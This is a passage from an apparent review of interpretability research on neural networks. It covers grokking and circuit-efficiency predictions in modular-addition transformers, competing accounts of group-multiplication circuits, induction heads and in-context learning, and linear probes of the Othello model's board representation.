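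Even a measure that correlates well can be unreliable for a particular network. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, because minor changes to the training settings can alter them a lot while barely affecting the network's performance. Stability alone isn't enough, since the number of parameters is unaffected by such changes but can't be used to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

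Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested whether a measure of sharpness and a measure of complexity explain generalization better together than alone. They tried sixteen such pairs, and well-chosen ones explained much of the variation in many settings. The results depended substantially on how far they moved the weights when measuring sharpness. Some failures remained, and they can't tell whether explaining these would require better measurements or a third factor.

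## Grokking: new behaviours predicted from competing circuits

In 2021, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, a late jump in test performance, in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. Researchers used one explanation of it to predict behaviour that nobody had reported before.

The usual task is addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers (one attention layer followed by one ordinary layer) on 30% of them. The networks soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), their accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

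### How the networks add

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how a trained network does the addition. It represents each number a as a rotation by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. Adding two numbers then means combining two rotations, which the network does using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The score for each possible answer c is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

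The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

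Nanda and colleagues then measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training with only these five frequencies. The rotation circuit had formed gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Test performance jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The discovery explained grokking after the fact, because the measurement requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and apply them to earlier stages.

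### Why the memorised answers disappear

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a theory of why the general circuit wins. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

prediction loss + (λ/2)P²

where P² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. As in the maximum-margin theory, larger outputs keep lowering the prediction loss even after the network gets every training example right. But they need larger weights, which raise the second term.

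Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as how strong an output it produces for a given weight size. If a memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training examples, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. In a simulation with these conditions, test loss fell late, as in real grokking. Test loss never fell when the researchers made the general circuit less efficient, and it fell immediately when both circuits learned at the same speed.

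A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example, which takes more weight for the same output strength. A general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. With only a handful of examples, though, memorising should take less weight than a general method, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. For example, if the general circuit needed squared weights totalling 1,000 and the memorising circuit needed 1 per example, the critical size would be 1,000 examples.

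### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this mechanism, without fitting a trend. They tested them on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, and ran some of the tests on nine other tasks.

The first prediction was that memorising circuits become less efficient as the dataset grows, while general circuits do not. The researchers trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get only a general circuit, and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the rotation algorithm. With more data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same output strength, and the general networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

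The second prediction was a new behaviour, ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient option. The network should then lose its ability to answer new questions, even though it already answers every remaining training example correctly. The researchers trained networks on all the sums, then continued on small subsets. Neural networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these subsets contained nothing new. As predicted, test accuracy stayed high for larger subsets and fell almost to zero for smaller ones, with a sharp transition between them.

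The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect how much the network forgets. The weight decay factor λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally, so changing it doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty, though it can change how long the process takes. This prediction was risky because someone without the theory might well expect stronger weight decay to erase more. For addition, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for all the strengths tested. Ungrokking was also common on the further tasks, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

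The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, concerned networks trained from scratch on datasets near the critical size. If the two circuits are equally efficient, training might produce either one or a mixture of both. With a mixture, test accuracy would rise late and only to a middling level.

A simplified model in the paper allows both outcomes. Running a circuit at strength s costs s^(2/κ)P² in squared weights, where P is now the circuit's weight size at strength 1 and κ describes how fast its output grows with its weights. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength. If κ is below 2, each circuit gets a strength proportional to

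P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. A memorising circuit that needs twice the weight size of the general circuit is then one-eighth as strong, and two equally efficient circuits are equally strong. In a plain network κ would be the number of layers of weights, so the model, taken literally, suggests that most real networks should end up with a single circuit. Varma and colleagues did not commit to predicting either a single circuit or a mixture.

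The researchers trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size so that random variation would balance the two circuits in some runs. At least 6 of the 200 clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, stayed at about 55% accuracy for some 10 million epochs and then reached 100%. The researchers guessed that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, their middling accuracy was a long pause rather than the stable mixture the theory describes.

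### How strong the evidence is

Varma and colleagues say they know of no other explanation of grokking that has made and confirmed "such surprising advance predictions". They deserve credit for predicting ungrokking, because it is easy to check for and they had never seen it reported. Their weight-decay prediction is also impressive, because the result could easily have contradicted it.

The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, is much weaker evidence for the theory. The paper lists it as confirmed but also acknowledges that the theory doesn't strictly imply it. A few runs showed that semi-grokking can happen, but if all 200 networks had either memorised or generalised fully, that would not have contradicted the theory.

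The paper presents the predictions and results together and mentions no dated record of the predictions, so readers have only the paper's account of which came first. The theory also drew on earlier measurements by Nanda's team, which had found the general circuit and shown that it develops slowly. Varma's team say that watching both circuits during training helped them form the theory. It therefore explains ordinary grokking after the fact, and the evidence that it can predict new behaviour comes mainly from the efficiency and ungrokking results.

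Researchers have to measure the critical size because the theory doesn't predict it, and the measurements vary with the network's starting point. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 sums. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

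A simpler theory, that training with weight decay tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, might also have predicted ungrokking. With very few training examples, those weights need not implement addition, so a network could lose its general solution without containing two distinct circuits. Ungrokking on its own therefore mainly supports the broader idea that weight decay favours the solution with the smallest weights. The sharpness of the transition is some evidence for two distinct circuits, and the separate efficiency measurements are more direct evidence.

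Later papers have used the idea of a critical size, though not always in its original form. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) places semi-grokking below the critical size, whereas Varma and colleagues predicted semi-grokking near that size and memorisation below it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measured a threshold in very small networks for how much of the task the training data must cover, and it treats the critical size as the counterpart of that threshold.

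### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues see the reliance on weight decay as their theory's biggest limitation. Nanda's networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay), but other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay, though it was slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues conclude that their explanation is incomplete but not wrong, and suggest that another pressure, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favours the general circuit, with weight decay adding to it. This would explain why grokking slows down but doesn't disappear as weight decay gets weaker. They proposed this extra pressure to explain results they already knew, so those results do little to confirm it.

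Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed instead that grokking occurs because a network first fits the training data with nearly frozen features, as in the neural tangent kernel theory, and only later learns features suited to the task. They trained a two-layer network on modular addition using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked while its total weight size increased, which Varma's theory can't explain in its original form. The suggested extension doesn't obviously help either, because the maximum-margin bias of gradient descent applies to losses that keep falling as outputs grow, and this network used squared error, which doesn't.

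If Kumar and colleagues are right, anything that makes features change sooner should shorten the delay. They tested this on the transformer setup from Nanda's experiments by adjusting a multiplier on the network's output. Changing the multiplier made grokking more or less pronounced, and a low enough setting eliminated the delay. They argue that large starting weights cause grokking in the same way, by keeping features nearly frozen early in training.

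Kumar and colleagues also predicted in advance when grokking could occur. To learn a polynomial of degree k in d inputs, a network with frozen features needs about d^k examples, while one that learns features can learn it from about d. For a quadratic in 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. They predicted that grokking was possible between these two amounts, especially if features changed late, and then produced it. Varma's theory was therefore soon no longer the only one with a successful prediction, although Kumar's was less surprising because theorists already knew both data requirements. Kumar and colleagues don't give a precise threshold or say how long the delay will be.

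The two theories partly explain different things. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops slowly, and initially frozen features are a plausible reason. Kumar's account explains the delay but doesn't by itself explain why a network that has already learned good features would lose them when researchers remove some training examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal account compatible with both ideas. A fast first phase ends near the frozen-feature solution, and a much slower second phase leads to a solution with learned features. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this change, and without it the change tends to be later and less sharp.

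Rounding errors may explain some of the failures to grok without regularisation. According to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Prieto and colleagues found in 2025 that unregularised training on these tasks can lead to "Softmax Collapse", a rounding failure in the step that turns output scores into probabilities. With ordinary 32-bit numbers and two possible answers, the loss on an example rounds to exactly zero once the right answer's score is about 17 ahead, which leaves little for the network to learn from. The collapse prevented grokking, and a more stable version of the calculation fixed the problem. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores small enough for training to continue, apart from any advantage it gives to circuits that need smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that weight size and grokking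 are often correlated, but that the causal relationship remains unclear.

### Two algorithms for the same task

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers who examined networks trained to combine these shuffles disagreed about the general circuit.

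Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation algorithm to any finite group. They proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the main network's output scores. Removing the parts their algorithm needed ruined the network's performance, but removing the rest did not reduce it.

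They also expected networks to learn the simplest sets of matrices, with none larger than 4 × 4, and to choose arbitrarily between the two 4 × 4 sets. Instead, networks often learned larger matrices, and they learned one of the 4 × 4 sets much more often than the other.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1. It concluded that most units in the hidden layer check where a single card goes. A combined shuffle moves a card from position 1 to position 5 only if the first shuffle moves it to some middle position and the second moves it from there to position 5. A unit adds one number that depends on where the first shuffle moves the card in position 1 and another that depends on which position the second shuffle moves to position 5. These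 numbers cancel if the middle positions match, so any total other than zero rules out that move. The network can identify the whole shuffle by combining 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending positions.

Stander and colleagues also relied on interventions. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the units that didn't fit their account left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, since the numbers still cancelled. They then replaced the function that turns negative values into zero with one that makes them positive, which let each unit detect every total except zero. The loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

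In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on a network that Stander's explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction. Passing the tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that both teams had described real properties of individual units but had missed how the units work together.

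Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two. They also suggest why Chughtai's expectation failed. The more common 4 × 4 set needs at least 25 units, while the other needs at least 100 of the 128 in Chughtai's main network. Wu and colleagues already knew how often networks learned each set when they proposed this reason, so it is accommodation rather than prediction.

To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used each one to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. An explanation that leaves out important details gives a weak guarantee. Across 100 networks, Stander's explanation never gave a useful one. Wu's guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave nothing useful for about half. Wu and colleagues caution that a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may have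 been too pessimistic. But many of the networks without a useful guarantee did differ from their account, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

Varma's theory requires only that a general circuit exists and that its weights don't have to grow with the amount of training data, so it doesn't depend on which of these algorithms is right.

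## Induction heads and the sudden start of learning from context

A language model can use information from its prompt that was never in its training data. If the prompt contains the invented entries "glim: red" and "drosk: blue", a good model will complete a second "glim:" with "red", although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. One measure of it is few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions a model gets right after a few solved examples in the prompt. The other is how much lower the loss is late in a text than early in it, since a model that uses context should predict later tokens better.

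Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that language models gain most of this ability, as judged by the second measure, in a short period early in training. Like the grokking researchers, they attributed an abrupt change to a circuit. They then tested the explanation by changing the network's design.

### How an induction head copies

Suppose a model has to predict the token that comes after A B C D A. An induction head predicts B because B followed A last time, and this takes two steps.

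1. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position holding B now also carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the "preceded by" information at every earlier position. It finds a match at B, attends there, and raises the score of B as the next token.

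An attention head scores an earlier position using only the information at that position and at the current one. B's position contains no information about A until the first step adds it, so the second step must happen in a later layer, and a standard model needs at least two attention layers.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this out from the weights of very small models that had attention layers but not the feed-forward layers that normally alternate with them. After seeing the pattern on normal text, they tested the models on random tokens repeated in the same order. The heads still attended to the right places, even though this input is far out-of-distribution and knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with it.

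The mechanism also implies that an induction head's weights should give high scores to matching tokens and raise the probability of whichever token the head attends to. All the induction heads showed both properties strongly. This check could have failed, because Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads for their strong connections to the earlier layer, and a strong connection need not favour matching tokens.

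Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with Olsson's paper. Scherlis's group replaced the attention pattern of the first head with the exact rule "attend to the previous token", which recovered 99% of the loss difference from ablating the head. A simple copying rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The description therefore accounts for nearly all of the first head's effect on the loss, but leaves out about a quarter of the induction head's.

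Evidence from larger models is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing random heads did not lower accuracy in either model. In the third model, OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3%. All three models had very low accuracy to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about models that copy well.

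Some models may also copy in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that in GPT-2 the early head finds the previous A and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the next position.

### A coincidence in time

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, somewhat earlier in the small models, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

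Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump. One-layer models had no induction heads and never became much better at in-context learning. In models with more layers, the changes in predictions also fitted the explanation. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, these models became better at predicting the end of a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

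Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. They had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so two changes could appear simultaneous when they weren't. Models might also learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other ways of using context. Removing an induction head from a finished model can't rule this out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this shows the finished model needs the head, but not that forming the head gave the model the ability.

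### The architectural test

If induction heads cause the jump, a design that makes them easier to form should make it happen earlier, or allow it in models that otherwise never show it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the keys, the lists of numbers that an attention head compares with the current token to decide where to attend. Normally the key at position j depends on the information at that position. In the "smeared key" design it becomes

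s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where kⱼ is the normal key and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. When s is near zero, the key at B's position is almost entirely A's key. A single layer can then match A and copy B, without help from an earlier head.

They reasoned that one-layer models with this change should show the jump, and that deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, a deeper model might instead improve partly at the new time and partly at the old one.

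The results matched the main hypothesis. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, while otherwise identical one-layer models did not. In two-layer models with smeared keys, the jump came earlier than in the unmodified versions. The detailed results cover only these two depths.

This prediction came from a mechanism rather than from extending a curve. It gave a direction but no number, and the part about deeper models was tentative. The part about one-layer models was riskier, because ordinary one-layer models had never shown the jump. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the jump requires a general ability to combine layers, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But the paper presents the prediction and result together, with no dated record of which came first.

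Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that these heads account for most of it. They gave the architectural test the same grade for both claims.

| Models | Architectural test | All evidence that the heads contribute | All evidence that they do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Medium | Strong | Strong |
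| Small, with feed-forward layers | Medium | Strong | Medium |
| Large | Weak | Medium | Medium |

The strong grades are based largely on ablations. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Feed-forward layers make ablation results harder to interpret, because removing a head can also disrupt later computations that depend on its output. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models, where their evidence was mainly correlational.

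### Predicting when the heads form

The mechanism implies that induction heads will form, but it doesn't give a date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which they appear:

N ≈ 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is their length in tokens. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. The formula's values correlated with the observed ones at 0.986, but this measures how well the formula fits completed runs.

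Olsson's small models provide a rough check of the formula on other runs. They used sequences of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. For these settings the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, but the change began at about 1 billion. The learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain the delay, but the formula has no term for warm-up.

Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on training data are a better test of the mechanism. Predicting B after A because B followed A earlier helps only if B usually follows A again. The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed them. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. When it followed more reliably, induction heads could form even if recurrences were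 fairly rare.

### Whether induction heads do most of the work

Later studies have supported the claims that induction heads exist in many models, copy repeated sequences and form early in training. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads in all eight small models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The claim that these heads account for most in-context learning has needed more qualification.

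Olsson and colleagues based that claim partly on looser kinds of matching. Some heads that copied random sequences also helped with translation. Another head placed about 65% of its attention on the right earlier examples when the model had to label pairs such as "March snake" by category. If such heads are common, copying heads could do much more than repeat text literally.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot accuracy directly in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a repeating pattern such as X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads with the strongest induction pattern, about ten heads, reduced this to 59.7%, not far above the 50%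 expected from guessing. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing that attention pattern.

Another kind of head complicates this result. In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the model can't copy the answer, Lima, from earlier text, so it has to infer the task and apply it to Peru. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of such a task. Adding that representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

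In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. They scored each head by how much this restored the right answer.

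In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both roles. But heads that scored highly for one role usually scored fairly highly for the other, so removing many induction heads also removes some that carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, even when they kept the top induction heads.

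The result was reversed for the measure Olsson had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using one name for both few-shot learning and better prediction of later tokens. Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence against treating induction heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models, but they don't refute Olsson's measurements.

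Crosbie and Shutova had not separated induction heads from function-vector heads. Their attention-blocking experiment doesn't fully solve this problem, because function-vector heads also attend strongly to the answers in the examples. The tasks also differed, and induction heads may be more useful when the answers, "Foo" and "Bar", can be copied from the prompt than on tasks like naming capitals.

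Function-vector heads may develop from induction heads during training. In the Pythia models, which have public copies from many stages of training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction heads help function-vector heads form. If so, removing induction heads during training should hinder function-vector heads. They leave that experiment to future work.

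The balance also seems to depend on how a model is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard model of 3 billion parameters with a "grown" one, made by duplicating layers during training, and a "looped" one, which applies some layers twice. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did in all three, and removing induction heads did more to reduce the benefit of a longer context. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads were descended from two heads in its original four layers.

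In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head reduced copying significantly in three models but only weakly, if at all, in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did at least as much damage. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that handles both speech and text, removing heads with the induction pattern hurt in-context learning far more than removing random heads. As in Crosbie and Shutova's study, the comparison with random heads doesn't show how many of the removed heads also carried task information.

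### In-context learning that fades

In Olsson's models, in-context learning stayed at about the same level after the jump. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that it can also disappear. They trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. The ninth character always appeared among the eight examples, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the context or memorise it.

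Singh and colleagues tested which method a network was using by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Singh's team ran most of its experiments for 50 million steps.

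Greater depth did not reliably help networks keep the ability to learn from context. The ability faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorise, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss. Both results fit the idea from grokking research that memorising more examples takes larger weights, although here the general method came first and memorisation replaced it. Kapl and colleagues saw the same rise and decline in 2026, and their grown and looped networks kept more of the ability than a standard network of the same depth.

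These experiments used artificial tasks in which memorising could fully replace copying. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases that a model can't have memorised, which may be why Olsson's language models kept the ability to learn from context. The induction-head mechanism explains how a network can learn this way, but predicting whether it will continue to also requires knowing what else could lower its training loss.

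## The Othello model: a recorded disagreement about linear features

The induction-head account assumes that one layer can store a fact such as "preceded by A" in a form that a later layer can read. According to the linear representation hypothesis, that form is a direction in the space of the network's activations. If a network has 512 activations for each token, they define a point in a 512-dimensional space. The hypothesis describes this point as approximately a sum

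h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is the fixed direction for one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Anyone who knows the directions can then read a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, and edit it by adding a multiple of v.

One reason to expect this is that every unit in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out any combination of features stored this way in a single step. Superposition makes the readings noisier because features then share dimensions. In 2022 an experiment with the board game Othello seemed to contradict the hypothesis.

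### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs far away, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, with no board, rules or colours. The trained model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second model, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of just 0.02%.

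To find out whether the model represented the board internally, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the model's best layer. Their error rate on the untrained network was about 25%, so they weren't just computing the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

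### Two expectations

Chris Olah, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, predicted that the model had an underlying linear representation of the board and that the nonlinear probe was doing an extra computation on top of it. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

The account of this disagreement comes from Neel Nanda, who had led the study of how networks add modulo 113. Nanda described Olah's prediction as pre-registered, but had heard about the discussion only afterwards and gave neither its date nor its wording. Wattenberg witnessed the prediction and held the opposite view. Both he and Olah commented on Nanda's work, and Wattenberg later co-wrote a paper about it, so they had a chance to object to the account. Outsiders still can't check exactly what Olah predicted.

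### Mine and theirs

Nanda found the linear representation while examining individual units. On odd-numbered moves, one unit in the sixth layer responded when D1 held a white disc and E2 held a black one. On even-numbered moves, it responded when the colours were swapped. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the unit was detecting an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2.

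This suggested labelling each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player who moves next. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes with these labels and tested them on 1,000 new games. The best layer gave 99.6% accuracy. When the labels were black and white instead, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

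A linear probe for colour has to fail if the model stores only ownership and whose turn it is. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let p be 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. An occupied square then has four possible cases:

| Next to move | Owner | r | p | Colour of the disc | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black | a + b + k |
| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + k |
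| Black | Theirs | −1 | 1 | White | −a + b + k |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | White | a − b + k |

The probe's score is a weighted sum, ar + bp + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. But the two scores for black add up to 2k, and so do the two for white, so no choice of a, b and k can make one sum positive and the other negative. If the four cases are equally common, a probe trained in the standard way does no better than chance. A nonlinear probe can multiply r by p, which gives the colour exactly, and Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probes had learned something equivalent.

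The size of the failure also fits. About 47% of squares are empty on average over a game, and a linear probe can detect them easily. A probe that got all of these right and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%, close to the 75% observed.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that was given the player who placed each disc but ignored all flips. This classifier identified colours with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe in that analysis. A similar classifier for "mine" and "theirs" reached 81%, while the linear probe reached 99%. The model's activations therefore represent the effects of flips linearly, and the 99% doesn't come only from information about who placed each disc.

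In hindsight, it is natural for this model to represent ownership. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so the model doesn't need to represent the colours themselves.

### Editing the board

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues had tested whether the model used the board information by editing its activations until their nonlinear probe detected a different disc on one square. If it did, its predicted moves should then be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

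These edits required repeated steps of gradient descent through the probe. Nanda and colleagues instead used the simple arithmetic that the linear hypothesis implies, adding a multiple of the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. With this method, the average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc.

Nanda considered the editing experiments the weakest part of the original project. They covered only a few positions, the strength of the edit needed tuning, and newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than moves that were already legal. The 2023 paper tested 1,000 cases, which fixed the first problem, but its edits still worked well only when the researchers changed enough layers. The researchers suggest that later layers may still use unedited information from earlier ones, or that the model may partly undo the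 edit.

The edits are good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, but weaker evidence that the representation is linear, because the nonlinear method worked almost as well. The main evidence for linearity is the probe's accuracy and the success of such a simple edit.

### How much the prediction was worth

Olah's prediction came from a general idea about how networks store information. It was risky, since one of the people who knew the experiment best expected the opposite. It was also vague, because as Nanda reports it, Olah predicted that some linear representation existed but did not specify that it would be in terms of "mine" and "theirs" or how accurate it would be.

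Success for a prediction of this kind supports the hypothesis more than failure weakens it. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a simple linear representation within a year if the hypothesis is right about this model, and a 5% chance of finding something that looks like one if it is wrong. Success then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 10, while a failed search only roughly halves them. If the search had failed, Olah could reasonably have replied that nobody had tried the right labels yet.

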